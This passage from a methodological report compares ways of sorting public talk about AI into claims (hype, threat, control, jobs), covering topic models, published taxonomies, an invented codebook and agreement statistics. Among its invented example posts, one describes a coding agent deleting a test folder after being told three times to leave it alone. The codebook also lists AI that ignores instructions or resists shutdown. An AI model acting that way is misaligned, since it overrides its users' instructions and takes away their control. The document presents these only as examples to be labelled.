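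Tins also asked what role AI plays in each story, using the seven kinds of character that the folklorist Vladimir Propp identified in Russian fairy tales. In the diabolical stories AI is the villain, while in the stories about tedious work it resembles the hero's helper. AI that falls short of its reputation is like the false hero, who takes credit for another's deeds. Tins admits that the matches are loose, because an online comment is much shorter and simpler than a fairy tale. Still, identifying these roles records the characters that a narrative needs and that a list of harms leaves out.

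This scheme has no separate type for the jobs claim. Talk of labour market changes appears among the diabolical stories, and a prediction that a "terminator" will take most human work appears in a discussion otherwise full of praise for ChatGPT. Tins sorted the threads by how people tell a story, and people can tell a story about jobs in any of the six ways. A reader with a different interest might have sorted the same 37 threads into jobs, schools, war and government.

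### Finding topics among words

To find out what subjects come up in public discussion of AI, Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 tweets from verified Twitter accounts, ending in April 2023. Each text contained at least one search term, such as "chatbot", "robot" or "machine learning". Because newspaper articles often cover several subjects, the team kept only the sentences near a search term, an average of 84 words per article.

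Their method finds "discourse atoms", which are topics located among words instead of among documents. A program first gives every word a vector, a long list of numbers, so that words used in similar surroundings have similar vectors. It then searches for a limited set of further vectors, the atoms, from which it can approximately rebuild the vector of every word:

word ≈ (weight 1 × atom 1) + (weight 2 × atom 2) + …

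Most of the weights are zero, so each word depends on only a few atoms. The word "chip" might combine an atom for computer hardware with one for medical implants. The researchers look at the words whose vectors lie closest to each atom and choose a label that describes its topic.

Older topic models treat each document as a bag of words in no particular order, and their topics typically stop making sense beyond 10 or 20. Discourse atoms usually remain coherent up to 100 or 200. Anthis and colleagues published a selection, including these from Twitter and the news:

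| Researchers' label | Source | Closest words |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk | Twitter | take over, destroy, utopia, singularity, wipe out |
| Job Replacement | News | beings, machines, replace, work alongside, displacing |
| Fear | Twitter | warned, fears, concerned about, declared, concerned |
| Existentialism | Twitter | answering, answer, answers, answered, scarier |

The labels are the researchers' interpretations, and some are more convincing than others. Few people who saw only the words "answering", "answer" and "answers" would think of existentialism. Even a good label can hide a disagreement. "Utopia" and "wipe out" are close to the same atom because people use them in similar discussions, although expecting AI to bring utopia is nearly the opposite of expecting it to wipe us out.

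Anthis and colleagues describe the atoms as building blocks rather than complete ideas. An entrepreneur might combine talk of graphics chips with talk of a new industrial revolution, while a critic might combine it with fear about the chips' environmental effects. The researchers used a program to find the atoms, then turned to people to learn how they combined them.

They held 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 44 AI professionals whom they had found through LinkedIn. The interviewers used topics from early versions of the models as prompts, and participants could raise subjects of their own. One researcher then coded 49 hours of recordings, producing 841 detailed codes and 213 broader ones. From the texts and interviews together, the team identified three debates:

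- **Method:** should people build AI top-down, from rules that experts write, or bottom-up, with systems that learn from data?
- **Mind:** is AI a tool, or something more like a coworker?
- **Morality:** should people slow AI development down or speed it up?

In the debate over method, a data scientist complained that models had failed when COVID-19 arrived because they had learned correlations instead of causes. In the debate over mind, a software engineer dismissed talk of AI coworkers as a marketing ploy, while another participant called one system an "early proto-entity". In the debate over morality, some participants wanted regulators to act faster, and one said his ethics were settled and needed no further discussion.

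The four public claims only partly overlap with these debates. The threat claim belongs mostly to the debate over morality. The hype claim appears in the debate over method and in the debate over mind, where people say that companies exaggerate how human their products are. None of the debates is about jobs, although job replacement was a topic in both the newspapers and the tweets. Most of the detailed evidence for the debates comes from interviews with people who build AI for a living, and they may argue about its methods more than the public does. Interviews with another group, such as call-centre staff, might have made jobs the main topic.

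### Starting from a few examples

Those three methods sort posts, stories or words. In *LLMTaxo*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started instead with factual claims, which they define as statements that someone can verify as true or false. They tested their method on posts about COVID-19 vaccines, climate change and cybersecurity, but not on posts about AI. It includes a step that the other methods lack.

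A program called ClaimBuster first scored each post for how likely it was to contain a factual claim worth checking, and the team kept those that scored above 0.5. This reduced 384,676 tweets about vaccines to 232,368. A second program turned each remaining post into a vector, and a third grouped posts with very similar vectors. For example, two tweets that said in slightly different words that the Pentagon had withdrawn its vaccine mandate would be in the same group. The team took one post from each group to represent the claim, which left 8,103 distinct claims about vaccines.

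They then used a language model to help label 100 of these claims with a broad, a medium and a detailed topic, and corrected the labels themselves. A representative selection became the "seed taxonomy", a small starter set of categories that another model could follow or extend when it labelled the rest. One post said that myocarditis, inflammation of the heart, was "up TEN times" because of the vaccine. Its labels, from broad to detailed, were "Vaccine Safety and Effectiveness", "Vaccine Side Effects" and "Myocarditis Side Effect".

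GPT-4o mini produced 1,668 broad topics for the climate posts without the seed, far too many to be useful, but only eight with it. Zephyr, a smaller model, still produced 124 with the seed. The seed makes a catalogue manageable, but it also gives the researchers' first 100 examples a strong influence over everything that follows. If none of those examples had mentioned nuclear power, for instance, the model might have put posts about it into the closest existing topic.

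The method also ignores claims that few people repeat. The grouping program couldn't find a close enough match for 48% of the climate posts, and the team deliberately dropped these as outliers because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times. This makes sense for fact-checkers with limited time, but the method could also drop a long, thoughtful post that makes a common claim in unusual words.

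Filtering for checkable facts could cause more trouble with AI. A fact-checker can verify "The company cut 200 jobs after buying a chatbot" now, but not "AI will end humanity", which is a forecast. A filter designed for the first kind of statement might discard much of what people say about the AI threat and a good deal of what they say about jobs.

### Why a topic or a harm is not yet a claim

"Job displacement" and "existential risk" are labels for topics, so nobody can affirm or deny them. Each label below could cover two statements that conflict or need different evidence. The statements are invented examples.

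| Label | One statement it could cover | Another statement it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Job displacement (Reddit) | "AI took my job" | "They blamed AI for cuts they'd planned for years" |
| Vendor hype (Reddit) | "This chatbot can't do what the brochure promised" | "The whole industry is lying about AGI" |
| Existential Risk (discourse atoms) | "The machines will wipe us out" | "The singularity will be a utopia" |
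| Myocarditis Side Effect (*LLMTaxo*) | "The vaccine is damaging hearts" | "The heart scare was nonsense" |

Even Zhang and colleagues, who began with claims, grouped them by topic. Two of the Estonian types are closer to claims, since people can argue about whether humans have qualities that AI lacks. But Tins used them to sort whole stories, and a story can contain several claims or none.

The difference can matter outside research. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a warning that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation. People may shorten it to "superintelligence is coming" as they pass it on, and a catalogue of topics would treat the two versions as the same. But the shorter version could excite investors and speed up the work that the warning was meant to slow. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down,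 was critical to the decision to start the company.

To turn any of these outputs into a catalogue of claims, analysts would have to break each post into separate statements and record what the writer does with each one. For the longer invented post, the result might look like this:

| Statement | Public claim | What the writer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaced half of its support team with a chatbot | Jobs | Reports it as a fact |
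| The chatbot can't do the work | Hype | Asserts it from experience |
| Managers believed an exaggerated sales pitch about AGI | Hype | Asserts it, perhaps as a guess |
| AI will take every office job | Jobs | Raises it with "if", without asserting it |

In the last row, the writer is frightened by the idea that AI will take every office job but doesn't say that it will. Other people quote a claim to mock it, or repeat it to ask whether it's true. A program that searched only for the claim's wording would wrongly count all of them as believers.

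Next, analysts would group statements that mean the same thing and write one standard sentence for each group. They couldn't rely on similar wording, because "AI will take our jobs" and "AI won't take our jobs" differ by a single word. Instead, the analysts, or a language model following their rules, would put two statements in separate groups if a person could consistently affirm one and deny the other. Koçak and colleagues made a similar comparison for podcast guests, but with a few hundred interviews rather than half a million posts.

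The model fees for trying this on Reddit needn't be expensive. Rowe and colleagues paid $184 for summaries of all 575,000 posts, and splitting the same posts into statements might cost several times that. Deciding how finely to divide the claims is harder. "AI will take most office jobs by 2030" and "AI will take all jobs eventually" could be two claims or two versions of one. If analysts combine them, the jobs claim will look more common, but the catalogue will no longer record when people expect the job losses to happen.

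## How are posts sorted into categories chosen in advance?

Analysts can also choose their categories before reading any posts, then sort the posts into them. This top-down approach makes results easier to compare across platforms and years because the categories stay the same, but a common claim may fit none of them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) applied an existing taxonomy of AI risks to news coverage and had to propose eight more categories, including one for existential risk.

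Some researchers start with a list of categories but allow additions. Koçak and colleagues gave their models 30 topics drawn from a Stanford report on AI and let them add a topic when none of the existing ones fit a podcast guest's conclusion.

Four published schemes for categorizing public talk about AI sort attitudes, stories, camps or people. None of them sorts claims, so claims about hype, threat, control and jobs do not fit neatly into their categories.

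### Attitudes and stories

The computer scientist Morris (2026), in *VET*, rates a text on three scales, whose initials give the framework its name:

- valence: how good or bad the writer thinks AI is, including its effects, the politics around it and any motives the writer attributes to the AI itself
- effectiveness: how accurate and reliable the writer thinks AI is, and how it compares with people
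- trajectory: how fast the writer expects AI to improve, people to adopt it and society to feel its effects

Morris uses the scales to distinguish four narratives that are common in the United States.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | One of Morris's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
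| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" |

"Hype" here means enthusiasm for AI, so posts complaining that AI is hype mostly belong under "Denial". Putting them under "Hype" would record the opposite of what their writers think.

Trajectory also combines three speeds that can differ. In the invented complaint about the support chatbot, the technology is poor but the employer has adopted it quickly. Morris finds this combination in Denial narratives and says the arguments appear to conflict, but an analyst who recorded the three speeds separately would see no contradiction.

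Morris designed VET to help the public judge exaggerated claims, and demonstrates it on well-known books, essays and statements, not on a sample of posts. The category names suit that purpose better than they suit counting posts, because anyone who files a post under Denial is judging the writer to be wrong. That judgment is fair when the writer says AI is useless, but a complaint about one chatbot may be accurate.

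Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, sort stories by what they recommend worrying about:

- existential risk: future systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results and perhaps extinction
- effective accelerationism: the benefits of rapid development far outweigh the risks, and the existential risk is close to zero
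- real, immediate societal risks: harms such as deepfake pornography are more pressing than speculation about extinction
- balanced risks: both kinds of risk are real, and policies should deal with them together

All four take a position on existential risk, which most ordinary posts don't. Someone who complains about deepfakes without mentioning extinction may or may not think deepfakes matter more.

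Morris objects that Normalcy would probably count as "balanced risks" in this scheme, which would make it look like the correct view. The objection to the flattering name is fair, but it is doubtful that Normalcy fits the category. The balanced narrative includes the view that existential risk is real, whereas Normalcy writers, by Morris's account, doubt that superintelligence is a meaningful or realistic goal. Their essays may not fit any of the four narratives.

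According to the Hertie School, Gilardi and colleagues also warn that the narratives may reflect commercial or political interests and call for research into the forces behind them. Their list is a starting point for such research, but it doesn't include rules for labelling a post.

### Camps and people

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare the "sociotechnical imaginaries" of three camps, meaning their shared visions of the future that technology could bring. They chose one manifesto-style text to represent each camp and asked the same questions of each text.

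| | Existential risk | Accelerationism | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "The Problem", by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", by Marc Andreessen | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute |
| What will the future look like? | Superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity | Technology brings ever-growing abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse it |
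| Who and what matter in society? | Everyone's survival | Ambition, markets and the people who build things | Solidarity, fairness and the people whom technology affects |
| What is the role of science and technology? | They can bring great progress or destruction | They can solve every material problem | They are political and never neutral |
| How much can people change? | Little, unless governments act together soon | A great deal, if governments leave markets alone | Little, unless communities organise and resist |

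Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as largely predetermined. This seems too strong, because each text makes the outcome depend on what people do.

They call their analysis a snapshot and leave a full taxonomy to others. One text can't show how far the members of a camp agree. The four questions also suit manifestos better than posts, because a two-sentence complaint will seldom answer more than one.

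*AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts people rather than posts. Brooks began with about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts and used the accounts they followed to find other influential people. A language model checked that each person posted mainly about AI, and Brooks removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. That left about 740 leading accounts and 400,000 of their tweets. A model summarised each person's views, and grouping the summaries produced five types.

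| Group | Outlook |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is coming soon and could be catastrophic, but good institutions and engineering can make it safe |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence will kill everyone by default, so the world should stop building it |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power and better algorithms will lead to AGI, and developers can solve safety problems along the way |
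| Open Source Democratizers | Sharing models openly makes AI safer and prevents monopolies |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models won't lead to AGI, and present harms deserve more attention |

The groups came from the data, so strictly speaking they are bottom-up. They become categories chosen in advance only when someone else uses them to sort new people or posts. The selection also limits the groups to insiders, so the 740 would not include an accountant who tweets twice a year about her fear of losing her job.

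Dupuis used a different method on Bluesky and Truth Social, chosen as proxies for the American left and right. GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each platform, then looked for agreements and disagreements. This comes closer to analyzing claims, but the model sometimes missed a joke and cited a post that meant the opposite. Dupuis reported that 64% of Bluesky claims were "very negative" about AI, but a commenter pointed out that the accompanying graph seemed to show 64% as somewhat negative. Dupuis replied that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory".

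### Where the four claims fall

This table shows the closest match for each claim.

| Claim | VET (Morris) | Four narratives (Gilardi and colleagues) | Three camps (Oldenburg and Papyshev) | Five groups (Brooks and Dupuis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Denial | No place | Critical AI, in part | Paradigm Skeptics |
| Threat | Doom | Existential risk; balanced risks | Existential risk | High P(doom)ers; Pragmatic Safety Establishment |
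| Control | No separate place; usually Doom | Part of existential risk | Part of existential risk | High P(doom)ers |
| Jobs | No separate place; Hype, Denial or Normalcy | No place named; nearest is immediate risks | No place named; nearest is critical AI | No place named; nearest is Paradigm Skeptics |

None of the schemes has a separate category for the jobs claim. In VET, it could fall under three of the four narratives. Morris's examples of Hype include Elon Musk's prediction that work will become irrelevant within about a decade. Under Denial, people lose their jobs to software that does them badly, and under Normalcy, new jobs make up for the lost ones. VET can therefore record how writers feel about losing jobs to AI, but counting the posts under each narrative wouldn't show how many were about jobs.

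All four schemes also tend to merge the claim that AI can't be controlled with the claim that it is a threat. This makes it hard to identify people who think AI is uncontrollable but not deadly, and to classify the view that AI is controllable but deadly. For example, a warning about a dictator with perfectly obedient AI fits Morris's Doom category, which includes misuse, but not Gilardi and colleagues' existential-risk narrative, which is about systems that escape human control.

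### A hierarchy of claims about climate change

Climate researchers have an older scheme that does sort claims. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, divide arguments against mainstream climate science and policy into five broad claims:

1. Global warming isn't happening.
2. Humans aren't causing it.
3. Its effects aren't bad.
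4. Solutions won't work.
5. Climate science and scientists are unreliable.

These contain 27 narrower claims and 49 still narrower ones. "Carbon dioxide is beneficial", for example, comes under the claim that the effects aren't bad.

Coan and colleagues started with a published list of climate myths and categories from earlier research. They labelled small batches of about 800 paragraphs, discussed each label, and added, merged or reworded claims until the list was stable. This method is mainly top-down, but it let them revise the list to fit the texts.

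Applying the list was harder. In a pilot study, agreement among 60 undergraduates averaged 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Coders did better with three short menus, one for each level, than with a single list of 82 options. The team also replaced the students with 30 volunteers who knew the subject.

Their experience suggests several rules for a catalogue of AI claims. One is to treat "no claim" as a normal answer. Even in text from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs, 93% of 31,000 randomly chosen paragraphs made no explicit contrarian claim. Another is to record what a paragraph claims without judging whether it is true. Coders did this, so they could choose a label without first resolving the scientific questions.

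Another rule is to allow several labels per passage. The 2021 study discarded paragraphs that coders had marked as containing more than one claim. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) call such paragraphs "the rule, not the exception" in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, a later study of speeches in the US Congress. One sentence from a speech needed four labels: fossil fuels are plentiful, the country needs them, they help the economy, and climate policy could destroy good jobs. Talk about AI is similar. More than half of the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues collected from podcast guests belonged to more than one topic.

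The climate scheme doesn't transfer completely to AI, however. Each of its five broad claims gives a reason to do less about climate change, whereas the four AI claims don't all support one position. Someone who says that AI is hype may be rejecting the threat claim, and many people post mainly to deny that AI will take jobs. An AI codebook therefore has to record denials as well as assertions.

### A small codebook for the four claims

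A codebook tells a person or a model which label to give. This invented one has two levels: the four claims (hype, threat, control and jobs) and ten narrower versions of them. Six rules apply to every post:

- Label what the post says, without looking up the writer's other views.
- Give as many labels as the post needs, or none.
- Copy the words that justify each label.
- Mark each claim as asserted, denied or only reported.
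- Read irony for what the writer means, if the post makes that clear. Otherwise write "unclear".
- Don't judge whether the claim is true.

| Code | Claim | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype 1 | AI does less than its makers say | Failure at a task the product should be able to do | Acting against an instruction (Control 1) |
| Hype 2 | Talk of AGI or danger is a sales pitch | Statements that companies use such talk to get money or attention | Disagreement about when AGI will arrive |
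| Hype 3 | Investors have overpaid for AI | Comparisons with past bubbles | News that a share price fell |
| Threat 1 | AI itself will destroy or disempower humanity | Forecasts and warnings that it could happen | Harm to particular people |
| Threat 2 | People will use AI to destroy or disempower humanity | Tyrants or terrorists with AI that obeys them | Fraud and other ordinary crime |
| Control 1 | People can't make AI behave as they intend | AI that ignores or works around instructions | Honest failure at a task (Hype 1) |
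| Control 2 | People will be unable to stop AI | AI that resists shutdown; copies that nobody can recall | Calls to stop AI, which imply that people can |
| Jobs 1 | AI has cost someone a job | Cuts that an employer has made or announced | Layoffs that the writer doesn't link to AI |
| Jobs 2 | AI will cost people their jobs | Forecasts, including of jobs lost to colleagues who use AI | Career questions that contain no forecast |
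| Jobs 3 | AI makes jobs worse | Lower pay, less freedom, or hours spent correcting AI | General complaints about work |

Several of the rules have precedents. Coan and colleagues withheld authors' names from their coders in 2021. The rule about copying words comes from *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), which required a language model to support each label with a quotation from a news article about mpox. The model also had to answer "no" if an article only implied a frame. This second rule prevents wild guesses but would make irony impossible to label correctly, so the invented codebook is less strict.

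How researchers handle claims that a text reports from someone else depends on what they want to know. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, excluded passages that gave outsiders' views, such as shareholder proposals, from its classification. This makes sense when the goal is to find out which risks a company itself acknowledges, but someone studying how widely a claim circulates would want to keep those passages. Marking them as "reported" makes both counts possible.

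Models need explicit instructions to distinguish people who make a claim from people who quote it in order to object. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested this distinction on false and hateful statements in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). GPT-4 wrongly labelled about 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation, and explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced such errors. Newer models may well make fewer of them, but the explanation is still worth including because it takes only a sentence or two.

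Here is how the codebook would apply to six invented posts.

| Post | Labels | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Which AI course should I take if I want a job in a data centre?" | None | It mentions AI and jobs but makes none of the claims |
| "Relax, everyone. The superintelligence that's going to enslave us just told me a weekend has three days." | Hype 1, asserted; Threat 1, denied | The writer is being ironic |
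| "A professor on the radio said AI could wipe us out. Does anyone know which programme that was?" | Threat 1, reported | The writer gives no opinion |
| "They're letting half the translators go in June, and the software that's replacing us can't tell a will from a shopping list." | Jobs 1, asserted; Hype 1, asserted | The writer makes two claims |
| "My coding agent deleted the test folder again after I'd told it three times to leave it alone. Still the best thing I've bought all year." | Control 1, asserted | The agent acted against an instruction |
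| "AI isn't coming for your job. The woman at the next desk who's learned to use it is." | Jobs 2, asserted | Someone still loses a job because of AI |

A program that searched for words such as "enslave" and "wipe us out" would label two posts here as threat posts, although neither writer makes the threat claim. A search for "job" would find the question about courses and miss the translators.

Some of the labels are debatable. The person joking about weekends may not have meant to deny that a future AI could be dangerous, so a cautious coder might mark that claim "unclear". The last post literally denies that AI will take your job, and it counts as a jobs claim only because of a rule in the codebook. Another team could reasonably give it a separate code. If the saying is popular, this choice could noticeably change the total for the jobs claim, so a team should publish its rules with its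 counts.

Using two levels of categories makes such disagreements matter less. Two coders who can't agree whether a post is Hype 1 or Hype 2 can still count it under hype. The narrower level also needs plenty of examples. In 2021, Coan and colleagues had too few to train their software on the third level of the climate scheme, so it used only the first two.

### When camps stand in for claims

Analysts can assign each person, rather than each statement, to a camp, which saves a lot of work but discards much of what people say. Morris cites essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples of Hype, then names both men as signatories of the 2023 extinction statement when discussing Doom. Someone can expect great benefits from AI and also see a real chance of disaster, so an analyst who gave each man one label would have to ignore part of what he said. A single summary of someone's tweets since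 March 2023 could also hide a change of mind.

Labelling a post by camp can also attribute beliefs to the poster that the post doesn't express. Brooks and Dupuis's High P(doom)ers want an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Someone who posts that nobody could switch off a superintelligence may want that too, may think a treaty is hopeless, or may have no opinion about one. The owner of the disobedient coding agent also makes a control claim, but probably wants a better agent rather than a halt.

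Camps also combine claims that need different evidence. The Paradigm Skeptics, for example, doubt that language models can lead to AGI and think present harms deserve more attention. Anyone who judged the camp as a whole would probably accept or reject both views together, even if new evidence affected only one.

Coan and colleagues had a version of this problem even though they were sorting claims. Their original list included support for nuclear power because climate contrarians often express it, but many people who accept climate science also do. In 2026 they acknowledged that the list had caused some confusion between contrarian claims and claims that contrarians tend to make. An AI codebook would have the same flaw if it classified "companies should publish their models" as a version of the claim that AI is hype just because many people who call AI hype also say it.

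Opposing camps often make the same claims. Dupuis found that users of Bluesky and Truth Social both distrusted technology billionaires and feared AI surveillance, despite their opposing politics. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, examine the supposed split between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. They find that the two groups do differ, especially over how likely AI is to escape control, but that both support many of the same policies and generally think technology companies don't take ethics seriously.

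Bristow and colleagues also worry that sorting people into exclusive groups makes conflicts worse, partly because it hides the people who agree with the other side on some point. An analyst who needs camps can avoid much of this by labelling claims first and then checking which ones the same people tend to make. The order matters because nobody can recover what a person said from the name of a camp.

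## How far can the labels and counts be trusted?

When a language model flags 575,000 Reddit posts as describing harm from AI, it wrongly includes some posts and misses others. Precision is the share of flagged posts that do describe such harm, and recall is the share of all posts describing such harm that the model flagged. Either can be high while the other is low. A model that flagged every post, for example, would have perfect recall but poor precision.

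To test their filter, Rowe and colleagues drew 50 flagged posts and 50 rejected ones at random. Two researchers judged each decision separately, then settled their disagreements. The filter's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 0.84. Its precision was 0.70 and its recall 0.97. Only one set of whole numbers fits these results:

| | Describes AI harm | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
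| Flagged | 35 | 15 |
| Rejected | 1 | 49 |

The recall of 0.97 is 35 out of 36, and it describes only this sample, half of which the model had flagged. In the full collection the model rejected nine posts for every one it flagged, so a missed post in the sample stands for many more than a flagged one does. Rowe and colleagues give no recall for the full collection, but their figures allow a rough estimate:

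- Correctly flagged: 70% of 575,000, or about 400,000 posts
- Missed: one in 50 of some 5.2 million rejected posts, or about 100,000
- Recall: 400,000 ÷ 500,000, or about 0.8

This estimate depends on a single missed post. With no misses in the sample, the estimated recall would be 1, and with two it would be 0.66. The usual 95% confidence interval for one miss in 50 rejected posts is about 0.05% to 10.6%, which corresponds to a recall between 0.42 and 0.99. Checking 1,000 rejected posts would take one person about 17 hours at a minute per post. If 20 of them were misses, the range for recall would narrow to about 0.72 to 0.86.

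About 170,000 flagged posts don't belong and about 100,000 that do belong are missing, so the true number would be around 500,000. Because these errors partly cancel out, the total is more trustworthy than the list of posts behind it.

### How much agreement is luck?

Precision and recall require a right answer to compare the model with. For posts about AI that answer has to come from people, and people disagree. Researchers therefore measure how often independent labellers agree, and correct for the agreement they would reach by guessing. The most common measure is Cohen's kappa:

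kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people look for the threat claim in 100 posts. Each finds it in ten posts, but only five posts are on both lists. They disagree about ten posts and agree about 90, so observed agreement is 0.90. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and "no" to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

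The 90% agreement is misleadingly high because most of it comes from posts about something else. The lower figure reflects that each person missed half of what the other found.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates expected agreement differently. Kappa assumes that someone who usually answers "no" would also usually guess "no", while AC1 assumes that lopsided answers mean most posts are easy and people seldom have to guess. In the example, AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa.

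Rowe and colleagues report both measures for each of their checks.

| What two researchers checked | Sample | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter decisions | 100 posts | 90.0% | 0.783 | 0.815 | 84.0% accuracy |
| Answers to the six codebook questions | 94 posts | 81.9% | 0.350 | 0.750 | 86.4% precision |
| Whether summaries were factual | 100 posts | 92.0% | 0.292 | 0.910 | 93.0% |
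| Whether summaries were complete | 100 posts | 93.0% | 0.190 | 0.923 | 96.0% |
| Match with MIT's list of risks | 24 entries | 87.5% | 0.790 | 0.822 | None |
| Category labels | 60 posts | 71.7% | 0.309 | 0.645 | 89.2% precision |

The last row matters most for counts of claims. The 60 posts had 129 labels in total, and the researchers judged whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct. The results imply expected agreement of about 0.59 for kappa and 0.20 for AC1. These differ because both researchers mostly answered "all". The figures roughly fit a split of 72% "all" and 28% "some", with hardly any "none" answers. For kappa, that split gives expected agreement of 0.72² + 0.28², or 0.60. AC1 multiplies each answer's share by the share of the other answers, adds the results and divides by one less than the number of possible answers, which gives (0.72 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.72)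 ÷ 2, or 0.20.

The comparison with MIT's list shows what happens when answers are more evenly spread: the two measures nearly coincide.

Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the lopsided answers and rely more on AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives them some support, finding that kappa starts to look misleadingly low once more than 60% of items have the same answer. But kappa also reveals a real weakness. When the researchers checked the model's answers about who had suffered the harm, they agreed on 12 of 14 posts, yet kappa was zero because one of them had accepted every answer. Someone could have done that without reading the posts, so the check gave no evidence that two people could recognise the same wrong answer.

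Words such as "fair" and "substantial" don't show how reliable the labels are either. On a popular scale for kappa, 0.309 is "fair" and 0.645 would be "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the scale's inventors acknowledged its cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1.

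The 89.2% precision also needs careful interpretation. It seems to be a score per post, because full marks for 47 posts and half marks for 13 would give that figure. All 60 posts had at least one correct label, which is encouraging. But the researchers judged labels the model had already chosen, which may have made them more lenient than if they had labelled the posts themselves. They also didn't look for labels the model had missed, so the check doesn't measure recall. The 129 labels average about two for each of the 59 possible categories and subcategories, far too few to estimate how often the model applies a particular label, such as "job displacement" or "vendor hype", incorrectly.

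### A second test, on data centres

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres into those in favour, those against and those without a stance. Two people with engineering backgrounds also labelled 300 of the posts, and the agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.786. The best of four models, DeepSeek v3.1, had an average kappa of 0.656 with the two people. The researchers describe this as 83% of the human ceiling, which is the ratio of the two kappas and not the share of posts the model labelled correctly.

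This is a better test than marking the model's answers, because the people chose their own labels. But they had also written the labelling rules, so people who hadn't would probably agree less. Agreement among the undergraduates who tried the climate codebook averaged only 0.19.

High agreement also can't show that a label means what readers think it means. The data-centre study's rules counted news of a rejected data centre as "against". Someone who posted a council's rejection without comment would therefore count as an opponent, and the people and the model could agree perfectly on that label.

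The model labelled 96 posts "favor", but Koyama and colleagues kept only 12 when they read them to identify themes. They dropped the others because the posts fitted no theme or because the model seemed to have mislabelled them, and they don't say how many they dropped for each reason. The study's ratio of 2.6 opposing posts to each favourable one could be too low if many of the "favor" labels were wrong, or too high if many of the opposing posts were just news.

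### How small errors lead to wrong conclusions

If a model missed a tenth of all posts about jobs every month, researchers could still see whether such posts were becoming more common. They would have a bigger problem if the model missed a larger share of posts from some groups than from others.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found errors of this uneven kind. Sociologists labelled 789 of 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their children, and three language models labelled the same material. ChatGPT's accuracy was 0.909, but it found secular aspirations about three times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists found them about 1.2 times as often.

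ChatGPT's mistakes also depended on who was speaking. In the sociologists' labels, low ambitions for a child's education were more common among refugees than among hosts. ChatGPT's labels showed a weak difference in the opposite direction. Small programs that Ashwin and colleagues trained on the sociologists' labels showed signs of such bias for only one of 19 labels.

They tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and newer models surely make fewer mistakes. But an overall accuracy score can't show whether a model makes more mistakes on some groups' posts than on others'. For example, a model might label an American programmer's complaint about AI more accurately than one from a call-centre worker in Manila. Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test their model in languages other than English.

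*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. It used 13 million labels, produced by 18 models for 37 tasks from published social science, to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic views than Labour ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. Labelling errors hid real differences more often than they created false ones.

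The risk varied from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some attempts to classify ideology or frames, which is worrying for studies of narratives. It was highest, at nearly 70%, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. A finding that posts about jobs are three times as common as posts about extinction is therefore much safer than a finding that their share rose from 10% to 11%.

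Dishonest researchers could have produced a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, just by choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choices in advance and report every combination they tried. They also found that 100 human labels often protected against false positives better than 100,000 model labels, though a sample that small can easily miss a real difference.

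### Would another model create the same categories?

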